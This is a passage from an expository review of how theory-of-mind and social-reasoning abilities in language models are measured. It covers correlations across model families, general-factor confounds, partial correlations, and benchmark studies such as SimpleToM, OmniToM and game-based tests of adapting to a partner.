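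The last step is to predict the scores of models left out of the analysis, because a factor that describes the models in the table may not describe any others. Researchers leave out all the models of one family, such as Llama or Qwen, and fit the analysis to the rest. They then predict the omitted family's scores on one test from its scores on the other tests. If hinting scores predict the family's false-belief scores better than arithmetic scores do, there is some reason to group hinting with false belief.

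### Why related models are not independent

Correlations are usually calculated on the assumption that each row of the table is a separate piece of evidence. This is roughly true of 50 strangers who volunteer for a study, but not of 50 language models, because models in the same family usually share a design and much of their training data, and some are only further-trained copies of others. The invented scores below show how much this can matter.

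| Model | False belief | Hinting |
|---|---|---|
| Family A, small | 50 | 56 |
| Family A, medium | 53 | 53 |
| Family A, large | 56 | 50 |
| Family B, small | 80 | 86 |
| Family B, medium | 83 | 83 |
| Family B, large | 86 | 80 |

The two tests correlate at 0.95 across all six models, but at −1 within each family, where the models that do better on false belief do worse on hinting. The high overall correlation comes entirely from the gap between the families, and anything that family B's developers did differently could have caused that gap. The six models in the table therefore provide closer to two observations than six of whether the tests agree.

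One way to handle related models is to remove near-duplicates. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes a study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac that began with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and kept 591. Another is to keep all the models but calculate the uncertainty by family. Hou and colleagues drew whole families at random thousands of times and recalculated their results for each draw. When members of a family behave alike, this gives wider intervals that better reflect the uncertainty.

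Even unrelated models would be an unusual sample. Kearns points out that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and that the set of models in use changes much faster than any human population. A correlation found among 2023 models may not hold among 2026 models.

### Two social tests among thirteen

Hou and colleagues gave 54 open-weight models from 23 families text versions of 13 tasks from cognitive psychology. The models had between 0.36 and 141 billion parameters. Eleven of the tasks concern memory, attention or confidence. In one, the model says whether the current letter matches the letter two places back. The two social tasks are the false-belief stories from the five-test battery and a test of recursive mindreading from EPITOME, with questions about mental states nested up to seven levels deep. They took the human results from the studies that originally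 used each task.

| False-belief test | People | Average of 54 models |
|---|---|---|
| False-belief stories | 98.3% | 77.2% |
| True-belief stories | 98.8% | 89.2% |
| Check questions | 67.3% | 29.6% |

Scores varied widely around the average. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, only two did worse than people on the false-belief stories. Between 16 and 34 of the 54 models answered all 14 main questions correctly, depending on how the researchers presented the stories. The false-belief test cannot rank models that all got perfect scores, so its correlation with any other test depends mostly on the weaker models. The low scores on the check questions are harder to explain, but people also missed a third of these questions, so the fixed scoring rules may have been too strict.

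On the recursive mindreading test, people's accuracy fell by about 1.7 percentage points for each extra level, and the models' fell by only 0.4. Guessing may explain part of this difference, because a model that guesses between two options gets about half the questions right at every level, and only 28 of the 54 models did reliably better than chance on the easiest control questions. The difference remained among those 28, so guessing doesn't fully explain it. But the models did better on the mental-state questions than on the control questions at some levels and worse at others, and Hou and colleagues do not interpret the smaller decline as better recursive reasoning.

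Across all 13 tasks, the first principal component explained 39 per cent of the variation in scores. If the tasks had been unrelated, it would have explained about 8 per cent, or somewhat more by chance. The component correlated 0.80 with the logarithm of parameter count, so it largely separates big models from small ones. When Hou and colleagues removed the effect of size from every task, the component's share fell to 27 per cent. Size therefore explains a good part of what the tasks have in common, but far from all of it.

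A second component explained about 17 per cent of the variance, compared with 14 per cent in random tables. Two memory and attention tasks loaded on it in the opposite direction from a betting task and a word-list task, but its make-up changed considerably with the choice of families. Hou and colleagues tested whether it reflected a habit of giving certain answers and found no reliable link.

To test whether the usual task labels are useful, they sorted the 13 tasks into five groups: working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, social reasoning and metacognition (judging one's own knowledge). For each model family in turn, they predicted its score on a task from the first component of the other 12 tasks. They then added the family's scores on the other tasks in the same group as predictors, after removing what the first component already explained. For false-belief scores, for example,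 they added only the recursive mindreading score, because the social reasoning group has no other tasks.

Grouping the tasks by psychological label reduced the prediction error by 3 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from a 6 per cent increase to a 6 per cent reduction. There are 600,600 ways to divide the 13 tasks into groups of the same sizes, and nearly 15 per cent of them did at least as well as the groups based on psychology. Tasks in the same group correlated no more strongly with each other than with tasks from other groups.

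The method might have been too weak to detect real groups, so Hou and colleagues tested it on simulated scores. When the simulated groups were about as strong as those in one sample of 345 people, the correct grouping beat at least 95 per cent of the random ones in 97 of 100 simulations. The method would therefore probably have detected groups of that strength, though it could have missed weaker ones.

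The result is weaker evidence about social cognition than about the labels in general. The two social tasks contribute only one of the 11 within-group correlations, so they could agree well without changing the total much. The 345 people in the comparison sample took no social tests, and nobody in the human samples took both social tasks, so there is no human correlation to compare with the models'. Hou and colleagues also tested no closed models, which leaves out most of the strongest ones, and did not check whether the stories were in the training data. Still, the study shows that a model's score on one task may not help predict its score on another, even when both are called "social reasoning".

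*Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) compares only nine models, all of which accept images, on the director task and on a task about animated triangles that move as if they had intentions. The rank correlation between the two was −0.19. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.5, so this is very weak evidence that the tasks disagree. The scores were also unusual. The director task score was the gap between the explicit and implicit versions of the task, and the triangles score was the distance from a reference group of adults. Eight of the nine models gave answers closest to one group of adults on the director task and to a different group on the triangles task, which is a better reason to doubt that one task could substitute for the other.

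### Theory of mind and indirect speech

The best behavioural evidence that social tests agree comes from a study that averaged scores across many datasets instead of comparing single ones. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested 48 open-weight models, from seven families and with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 22 datasets on theory of mind and 16 on pragmatics. The pragmatics datasets cover ten ways in which people mean more than they say. They wanted to know whether a model uses the same internal mechanisms for both kinds of task, which they examined directly in later experiments. If it does, models that are good at one should be good at the other.

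The two averages had a correlation of 0.68. The 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 0.49 to 0.81 if the 48 models were independent, but from −0.15 to 0.95 if all the models in a family behaved identically, because there would then be only seven observations. The actual uncertainty is between these extremes. A positive relationship is likely, but its strength is much less certain than it would be with 48 independent models.

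Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested whether the kind of task in a dataset helps predict a model's accuracy once the model's family, size and type of training are taken into account. They found no difference between theory of mind and pragmatics, and they count this in favour of shared machinery. This support is weak because the estimate is imprecise. The difference was −0.03 on the scale of their regression, with an interval from −0.74 to 0.67, so it could be larger than the gap of 0.26 between small and medium-sized models. Even if average accuracy were the same on both kinds of task, the models that did well on one might not do well on the other.

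Their comparison of theory of mind with general language ability is more useful. The researchers predicted each model's pragmatics score from its size, its type of training and either its average theory-of-mind score or its average score on two language benchmarks. The benchmarks were BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, and SNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The theory-of-mind average predicted pragmatics clearly better. On scores not used to fit the regressions, the regression with the theory-of-mind average assigned the correct value about 1.4 times as much probability per model as the one with the language average.

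This makes it unlikely that a grasp of grammar explains the link, but other explanations remain. Most pragmatics and theory-of-mind items require the model to read a short scene and choose between answers, which BLiMP does not. A model that follows long instructions well will therefore gain on both social averages and much less on the language one. The theory-of-mind average is also probably less noisy, because it draws on 22 datasets and the language average on only two, and a less noisy score predicts better even if what it measures is no more relevant. Finally, the comparison shows which score predicts better, but not how much theory of mind adds when a model's general ability is already known, which is a harder question.

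An average over 22 datasets can also hide disagreement within theory of mind. Tsvilodub and colleagues labelled each dataset with the ATOMS categories it seemed to involve, and found that the labels improved their predictions of accuracy, with the perception label helping most. Some kinds of theory-of-mind dataset are therefore harder than others for models in general, but convergent validity depends on whether the datasets rank the models similarly, which this result does not establish.

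### The general factor

A simpler explanation for the 0.68 is that some models are better than others at nearly everything. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. Parallel analysis did not support adding a second factor.

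If a factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variation, the typical loading is about √0.75, or 0.87, and two typical benchmarks correlate about 0.75. Theory-of-mind and pragmatics scores would correlate 0.68 through this factor alone if each had a loading of about 0.82 (0.82² ≈ 0.68), which is ordinary among the ten benchmarks. The correlation that Tsvilodub and colleagues found is therefore about what one would expect if theory of mind and pragmatics shared only what all benchmarks share. They may still have something else in common, because nobody measured their loadings on this factor.

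Earlier studies found similar patterns. Kearns reports an average correlation between benchmarks of 0.56 in a study of 29 models and 0.73 among the 591 models that Ilić and Gignac kept in their analysis. Ilić and Gignac tried to fit separate factors for abilities such as reasoning and reading, based on a theory of human intelligence, but could not. Their final model had one general factor and one that combined knowledge and reading.

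Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found the same problem with a wider range of tests, comparing 56 benchmarks on 53 models. Benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning, often correlated no more strongly with each other than with benchmarks of a different capability. Safety benchmarks often correlated weakly, even when they supposedly measured the same thing. So tests don't always agree closely, even when the models differ greatly in quality. Social tests could resemble the capability benchmarks, which would mainly put their discriminant validity in doubt, or the safety benchmarks, in which case they would fail on convergent validity as well.

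A general factor in models also need not be the same as general intelligence in people. The models in these tables differ enormously in size and in how much text they learned from, so almost any two tests would correlate across them, as they would in a study of people that mixed toddlers with professors.

Some tests correlate only weakly with the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues gave up to ten models a visual pattern-completion test, and scores on it correlated only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. Yet they correlated 0.87 with scores on another test of abstract visual reasoning among the six models that had taken both. These figures are rough because so few models were tested, but they illustrate the pattern researchers would need to find for social tests, whose scores would have to correlate strongly with one another and weakly with scores on other tests.

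### Holding general ability constant

The standard way to check whether two scores share anything beyond a third is a partial correlation. It estimates how strongly the two would correlate among models with the same general ability. If x is the theory-of-mind score, y the pragmatics score and z general ability, the formula is

r(xy given z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) × r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²) × (1 − r(yz)²))

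The product r(xz) × r(yz) is the correlation that x and y would have if general ability were their only link. The formula subtracts this product and rescales the remainder. Tsvilodub and colleagues did not report how their scores correlate with general ability, so the values in the left-hand column below are invented. The correlation between theory of mind and pragmatics is 0.68 in every row.

| Correlation of each score with general ability | Partial correlation |
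|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 0.70 | 0.37 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.82 | 0.02 |

For the third row, the calculation is (0.68 − 0.80 × 0.80) / √((1 − 0.64) × (1 − 0.64)) = 0.04 / 0.36 = 0.11. If the correlations are 0.70 instead of 0.80, the result is (0.68 − 0.49) / 0.51 = 0.37. Theory of mind and pragmatics could therefore have almost nothing or a good deal in common, depending on a modest difference in these unmeasured correlations.

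Even if the missing correlations were available, 48 models would be too few for a firm answer. If the models were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about −0.18 to 0.39 for a partial correlation of 0.11, and about 0.10 to 0.60 for one of 0.37. These intervals overlap considerably, and they would usually be wider for related models.

An unreliable measure of general ability can also make the social tests appear to share something beyond general ability. Suppose each social test score has a true correlation of 0.80 with general ability, but the general test has a reliability of 0.80. Under the correction for unreliability described earlier, the observed correlations would be 0.80 × √0.80, or 0.72, and the partial correlation would be 0.34 instead of 0.11. The study by Tsvilodub and colleagues likely has the same kind of error, because its two language benchmarks are a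 fairly narrow control.

Researchers can also control for too much. If the general score includes reading comprehension questions about what characters want, subtracting it removes some of the ability they are trying to measure. And if more training improves both reasoning about beliefs and mathematics, the two will improve together even though both abilities are real. A partial correlation near zero would then show only that the tests can't separate social cognition from general ability in this set of models.

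*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) examines whether commonsense benchmarks predict how well models do on other tasks. After controlling for model size, family and scores on other benchmarks, and correcting for the number of tests, it found no statistically significant partial correlations, though the small number of models limited the chance of finding one. Commonsense scores did improve predictions for model families left out of the fit on some tasks, including one about presupposition (what a sentence takes for granted). The commonsense benchmarks may therefore still measure something the other benchmarks don't, which is a good reason to run both analyses on social tests.

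### Modelling size or rating the items

Kearns tries to deal with the general factor by including model size in the factor analysis itself. The data are the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, ranging from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm. Scores on different tasks correlated 0.64 on average. Kearns fitted a curve that predicts each task's score from the number of parameters, and correlated what was left over. The average correlation then fell to 0.48. Once again, size accounts for only part of the agreement.

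An ordinary factor analysis of these scores produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the variation that the tasks shared. In Kearns's own method, the structured capabilities model, the number of parameters influences a few underlying capabilities, which combine with task-specific errors to produce the scores. The method also converts accuracies to a scale that allows for guessing and for the 100 per cent ceiling. It produced two large factors, which accounted for 41 and 36 per cent of the shared variation, and a smaller one, which accounted for 14 per cent.

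This result seems to come mostly from converting the scores, although it looks like evidence that size was hiding separate capabilities. When Kearns converted the scores and left size out, the factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 per cent, almost the same as before. The three main factors also still correlated with size. Adding size improved the fit on the two indices that reward simplicity and worsened it on the others.

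Kearns also tested whether the capabilities could predict a task left out of the analysis. The average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method based on principal components, and it was smaller on 12 of the 19 tasks. This difference could easily be due to chance. Another problem is that many of the 4,395 models may be closely related, because Kearns removed only models with incomplete results.

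The greatest drawback of this approach for social tests is that it depends on parameter counts, which developers of closed models often don't publish. Size is an imperfect measure of general ability, as Rivière and colleagues found with the undertrained Pythia models. The analysis would also have to include the amount of training text, which developers of closed models often keep secret.

The alternative is to look at what each question demands. Lexin Zhou, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues take this approach in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, which *Nature* published in 2026. The idea is to rate items by the abilities they require, so that a model's results can show which demands it copes with. An invented example shows what this could add. Suppose a researcher rates questions on how much reasoning about beliefs they need and how much reading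 they need, and two models get the following results:

| Questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Little reading, little reasoning about beliefs | 95% | 95% |
| Little reading, much reasoning about beliefs | 90% | 60% |
| Much reading, little reasoning about beliefs | 60% | 90% |
| Much reading, much reasoning about beliefs | 55% | 55% |

Both models average 75 per cent. But model A loses most of its points on long texts, whatever the question is about, whereas model B handles long texts unless the question also requires reasoning about beliefs. Neither a correlation between total scores nor a factor analysis of them could reveal this difference.

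Ratings work for a single model and need only its answers, so a researcher could use them on a closed model without knowing its size or having 50 others to compare it with. Factor analysis needs many models, but it can find a pattern that nobody expected, such as false-belief scores that correlate more with arithmetic scores than with hinting scores.

Ratings depend on someone's judgment of what an item demands. A rater may give a false-belief story a high mark for reasoning about beliefs, while a model answers it by reacting to the word "thinks". Hou and colleagues make a similar point about their own five groups, whose labels show where the tasks came from but do not establish which abilities the models use. Ratings, like other labels, therefore need to be checked against models' results. If the belief rating is right, a model's results on highly rated questions in one format should help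 predict its results on highly rated questions in another format, and should predict them better than its results on equally difficult questions unrelated to minds.

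## Consistency across questions and performance in interaction

A model can do well on every separate test and still give answers that contradict one another, or work out what someone believes but fail to use this when it has to act. Psychologists rarely check for either problem in people, because someone who says that Sally thinks her marble is in the basket will normally also expect her to look there, and would wait by the basket to surprise her. Researchers can't assume that a language model's answers and actions will be consistent in this way.

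### One causal model or several

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, take the word "theory" literally. For them, theory of mind is a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour, and it has three features:

- It is coherent, which means that it combines beliefs, desires and costs in a systematic way.
- It is abstract, or domain-general, so the same principles apply in situations that look quite different.
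- It is consistent, so what it infers about a person's mind from an action agrees with the action it would predict from that state of mind.

This standard is looser than computation matching because the causal model doesn't have to resemble a human one. A language model that consistently predicted that everyone would choose what they liked least would meet the standard.

In the simpler of their two tasks, Jason stands in a room with a box beside him and a basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. He can't see inside either one, so he has to rely on his beliefs about what they hold, and he likes at least one of the two fruits. Combining 9 pairs of beliefs, 3 sets of likes and dislikes and 9 possible pairs of contents gives 243 versions. In each, GPT-4o had to predict which container Jason would open. He has reason to walk to the basket only if he thinks the box holds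 no fruit he likes and the basket holds some. That is true of 4 of the 27 combinations of belief and desire, so "box" is the right answer about 85 per cent of the time.

GPT-4o's predictions were closest to those of a rule-based model that weighs beliefs, desires and distance. They agreed less with simpler models that ignored some of these factors, including one that always chose the box. Judged by this task alone, GPT-4o seemed to have a coherent theory of mind.

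The other task sets the same problem at a foreign film festival. A character who doesn't speak the local language has to choose between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or both. Waiting replaces walking, and each of the 243 versions has a counterpart in the fruit task. GPT-4o's answers still agreed best with the full rule-based model, but less closely than in the fruit task. Muchovej and colleagues then checked whether its answers in one task predicted its answers in the other. They also reversed the question, giving GPT-4o an action and asking what the character believed or wanted. If a single set of principles produced the answers, the correlations should be close to 1.

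| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| What the character will do | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| What the character believes | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| What the character wants | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

The two tasks are not quite equivalent. Jason can take an apple from a mixed box and leave the oranges, but nobody can watch only the romance in an action-romance, so a careful reader might wait for a pure romance in cases where Jason would not cross the room. This difference affects only a few of the 27 combinations, so it probably explains a small part of the gap.

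To test consistency, the researchers compared GPT-4o's predictions with its inferences within each task. For example, GPT-4o might give Jason an 80 per cent chance of opening the basket if he dislikes oranges and a 10 per cent chance if he likes them. If he is equally likely to like or dislike oranges beforehand and then opens the basket, the probability that he dislikes them is, by Bayes' rule, 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.10), or 89 per cent. If GPT-4o answers 50 per cent when asked directly, its prediction and its inference do not come from the same causal model. In a more lenient check, the researchers put the inferred mental state back into the prediction question and checked only whether GPT-4o then predicted the action Jason took. GPT-4o fell short on both checks in both tasks.

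Muchovej and colleagues ran these tests in November 2024 on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They found that a model can make human-like predictions in one setting without applying the same principles in another, so one good score is not enough to infer a general theory of mind. The result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, especially reasoning models. The researchers tested only one model, but they expect others to fail too because language models struggle to recover causal structure from statistical patterns. They report no human results, so it is unclear how close people would come to perfect consistency.

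### Writing out who believes what

Another way to look for contradictions is to have a model list everything that each character believes. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) does this with 895 stories from ToMBench. In the paper's example, Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box but also write that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket. Bob did not see the move, so he should expect Alice to think the ball is still in the box. The usual question about where Bob will look would not reveal this mistake.

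The reference lists contain 22,343 statements, about a third of them plain facts of the story and the rest beliefs. Bawatneh and colleagues scored each model with F1, which combines the share of the model's statements that match the reference list with the share of the reference list that the model found. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 61.6 out of 100. Models found plain facts more reliably than beliefs. When they labeled beliefs from the reference lists, one of their main weaknesses was deciding whether information was private, shared or public. Some models also answered every ordinary question about a story correctly but described a character as knowing about an event that happened while that character was absent.

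Gemma 3 27B came second of nine models at listing beliefs and last at answering the ordinary questions. The apparent evidence that the two tasks measure different things depends heavily on this one model. The published scores give a rank correlation between the tasks of 0.40 across all nine models and 0.81 without Gemma.

The F1 scores call for caution because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists and GPT-5 judged which statements matched. Claude scored only 72.9 on 21 stories that people annotated, even with worked examples in its instructions. When Llama 3.3 replaced GPT-5 as the judge, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, although the models' ranking barely changed. Gemini's score of 61.6 therefore doesn't mean that it got nearly 40 per cent of the beliefs wrong.

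### Stating a belief and applying it

A model that can identify what a character believes should also be able to predict what the character will do. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SimpleToM* with 1,147 two-sentence stories, and later added results for newer models. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions: whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy.

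| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

A score of 15 per cent is far worse than guessing. GPT-4o usually judged Mary as if she knew about the mould, even though it had just said, in answer to a separate question, that she did not. Reasoning models did better on the whole, but GPT-5 did worse than the older o1-preview on both of the harder questions.

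The gap may be partly due to the design. The character is always unaware and the behaviour is always reasonable, so the right answers to those questions never change, as in the standard faux pas test. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models in the study, scored 91.8 per cent on awareness, while the larger 3B version scored 62.1 per cent, which suggests that a tendency to answer no can raise the score. The question about what Mary will do is less vulnerable to this because its options change from story to story.

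*Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to understand the gap by dividing social reasoning into two steps: deciding whether a situation calls for thinking about someone's mind, and then drawing the right conclusion about it. Most written tests make the need obvious by asking about a belief. On two difficult benchmarks, GPT-4o could identify almost perfectly how many levels of belief a question required, and its mistakes came later, in the reasoning. When asked what Mary will do, rather than whether she is aware of the mould, the model must realise for itself that it needs to consider her mind.

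An experiment by Gu and colleagues supports this explanation. They put the awareness question and the model's own answer into the prompt before asking what the character would do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0 to 96.9 per cent, and GPT-4o's from 49.5 to 82.8 per cent. A general instruction to think step by step helped GPT-4o much less, raising its accuracy to 62.8 per cent. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned about how dangerous the snake was and concluded that the neighbour would keep away, without considering that the neighbour did not know it was there.

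The reminder closes only part of the gap. Even with it, GPT-4o called the character's behaviour reasonable only 42.2 per cent of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 84.1 per cent. "Reasonable" is also ambiguous, since buying mouldy crisps is a sensible choice with a bad outcome.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

In a conversation or game, a model has to predict other people's behaviour and choose its own. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) call the ability to predict others "literal theory of mind" and the ability to adapt to them "functional theory of mind". They argue that most benchmarks for language models are "broken" because they measure only prediction.

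Their simplest experiment is 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner that always makes the same move. If the partner always plays rock, a sensible player soon switches to paper. Riemer and colleagues measured adaptation by regret, the average number of points a player loses per round by not making the best response:

regret per round = (1/T) × [(r₁* − r₁) + (r₂* − r₂) + … + (r_T* − r_T)]

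Here T is the number of rounds, r is the player's reward in a round, and r* is the reward from the best possible play. A win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Choosing evenly among the three moves earns 0 on average, whereas always playing the winning move earns 1, so a player that ignores its partner has a regret of about 1.

The last column below shows the regret that each player would have had if it had made the best response to its own predictions.

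| Player | Correct predictions | Actual regret | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

LLaMA-2 70B correctly predicted its partner's move almost every time, but its own moves did not reflect those predictions. Mixtral adapted somewhat better but showed a similar gap between prediction and play in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in a coordination game called Battle of the Sexes. By contrast, the small DeepSeek reasoning model's stated predictions were often wrong, but it beat the fixed partner at least as well as the learning program did. It was less dependable against a partner that responded to its moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, its regret against such a partner was 4.79 per round, compared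 with 0.25 for the learning program.

Choosing evenly among the three moves, as LLaMA-2 does, is the only strategy that no opponent can exploit, so a game theorist might defend it. Riemer and colleagues reply that it protects against the worst possible opponent but misses the chance to do well against the actual one. This matters for an assistant because the people who use it want it to adapt to them.

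The experiment is better evidence of the models' failures than of what success would mean. The learning program plays very well by counting earlier moves, without representing anyone's beliefs or wishes, so adapting to a partner that always plays rock does not prove theory of mind in the usual sense. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define theory of mind by the problem it solves rather than by how a system solves it.

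### Changing beliefs and coordinating without talking

More recent tests set tasks in which beliefs matter more. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to arrange events so that a character would end up with a particular belief, rather than to say what Sally believes, as in the false-belief task. A model could send characters in and out of rooms and move objects, but could not tell anyone anything. For example, to make Liam wrongly believe that Ava is in the break room, it could bring both of them there, send Liam out and then move Ava. Harder tasks involved beliefs about another character's beliefs, or combined up to three goals.

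Six models attempted 600 such tasks, set in places such as a hospital and a wedding reception. Forty people did 15 tasks each. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 per cent of the tasks and was the only model to outperform people. The comparison is only approximate, because the people, unlike the models, used a click-and-drag display, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed either of two easy practice tasks. People's success varied less between settings than GPT-5's did. Both people and models were better at producing true beliefs than false ones. The characters always went where they were sent, which real people may not do.

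In a July 2026 study, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, had two copies of a model try to choose the same word without communicating. They were looking for what economists call a Schelling point, an option that stands out enough for people to converge on it. In one game, one player is a tailor and the other a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on what the players know about each other:

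| What the players know | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's job | Stitches | It suits both of them |
| Only the tailor knows the other's job | Scalpel | The surgeon has only their own job to go on, and the tailor can allow for this |
| Neither knows the other's job | Bicycle | It is the only word that has nothing to do with either job |

Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word in nearly every game of the first two kinds. When neither player knew the other's job, it struggled unless prompted to consider what the other player knew. Most of the other 13 models converged on the expected word in only 20 to 30 per cent of games in which one player had more information. Two players choosing at random would both pick it about 6 per cent of the time (1/4 × 1/4). Models often overestimated what the other player knew. In many other failed games, they tracked what both players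 knew but still chose different words, much as LLaMA-2 failed to act on its own predictions.

In this pilot study, each model played only ten games for each combination of prompt and knowledge condition, so a success rate of 30 per cent can mean three successful games. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, which may have helped it find the intended word. Rocca and colleagues did not test people, and two strangers might not settle on "bicycle".

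### Separating social reasoning from planning and memory

A natural objection to all these tests is that they demand more than theory of mind. To make Liam believe something false, a model has to plan several moves ahead and remember where everyone is. It may therefore fail because it plans or remembers poorly, or succeed more through good planning than through understanding Liam. Control conditions can help if they remove one demand at a time and leave most of the task unchanged.

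Slater and colleagues made a question-and-answer version of every task. The model read a story in which events had already produced the required beliefs, so it did not have to plan. It passed if it answered every question about those beliefs correctly. The percentages below come from the team's published counts for the 440 false-belief tasks.

| Model | Passed by answering questions | Passed by acting |
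|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |

Although Gemini scored low on acting, it had the best score on the questions. It could evidently follow who believes what, but had more trouble bringing those beliefs about. GPT-5 was by far the best of these four models at acting, but the questions alone would have ranked it last.

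Even more oddly, GPT-5 was only slightly more likely to succeed by acting on tasks where it had answered the questions correctly. It succeeded in 82 per cent of those tasks, and in 74 of the 102 (73 per cent) where it had failed the questions. Slater and colleagues could not explain this, but suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better at tasks in that format. The stories may also have been harder to follow than necessary, whereas a model that acts can choose a simple way to reach the goal.

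A control can also require planning without requiring reasoning about beliefs. Every model and the human group did better on goals only about the actual state of the world than on goals about beliefs. This suggests that beliefs add some difficulty of their own, but goals about beliefs may also take more moves, so matching the number of moves would make the comparison fairer.

In the games, Riemer and colleagues removed the need for prediction by telling LLaMA-3 70B what its partner was about to do. Its regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors was still 0.24, or 0.15 with a reminder to maximise its reward. Failing to play paper when told that the partner will play rock is a problem other than theory of mind. Removing the record of earlier rounds raised the model's regret to 1.28, although it no longer needed that record. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same change cut its regret from about 0.8 to 0.2.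 They conclude that the model had difficulty reasoning over long inputs. Some of what they call a failure of functional theory of mind is therefore a more general failure to use information.

The word game includes a control condition in which both players know each other's jobs, but the instructions and words stay the same. Most models missed the expected word in more than half of those games too, so their failures in the harder conditions are weak evidence that they struggle when players' knowledge is unequal. Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures are stronger evidence, because it had mastered the easier versions.

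### Whether better test scores lead to better help

A well-controlled game is still a test, and its predictive validity depends on how models perform outside it. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether methods that developers had proposed for improving theory of mind also made models more useful. This resembles Cronbach and Meehl's check on whether coaching improves pupils' schoolwork along with their test scores.

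Researchers prompted GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B in two ways, either to anticipate the user's needs or to take the user's perspective. They also trained both models on example theory-of-mind questions, and trained Llama by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The altered models then worked on mathematics, physics, moral questions, coding and document editing with simulated users, and gave emotional support in counselling conversations.

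None of the methods produced a statistically significant improvement on the practical tasks. On one set of questions, GPT-4o scored 83.2 per cent without the methods and between 82.6 and 83.4 per cent with them. Results were better in counselling, where the prompt about anticipating needs raised GPT-4o's average rating from 7.37 to 7.58 on one dataset and from 7.36 to 7.54 on the other. But that prompt also included an instruction to keep a "helpful, engaging, and supportive tone", which could by itself make the model's replies seem more empathetic. Testing a control prompt with only the instruction about tone would show how much of the gain came from thinking about the user. Both kinds of training lowered Llama's ratings for ethical conduct.

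Gong and colleagues also asked 100 people to talk to the models about a problem such as a job crisis or academic pressure. In each of three rounds, participants ranked anonymous replies from different versions of one model. Their rankings showed no significant preference among the versions in either model family (p = 0.52 for GPT-4o and 0.94 for Llama). The conversation continued from whichever reply the participant liked best, so no version could adapt to the person through a conversation of its own. The study was therefore better suited to detecting differences in single replies than in whole conversations.

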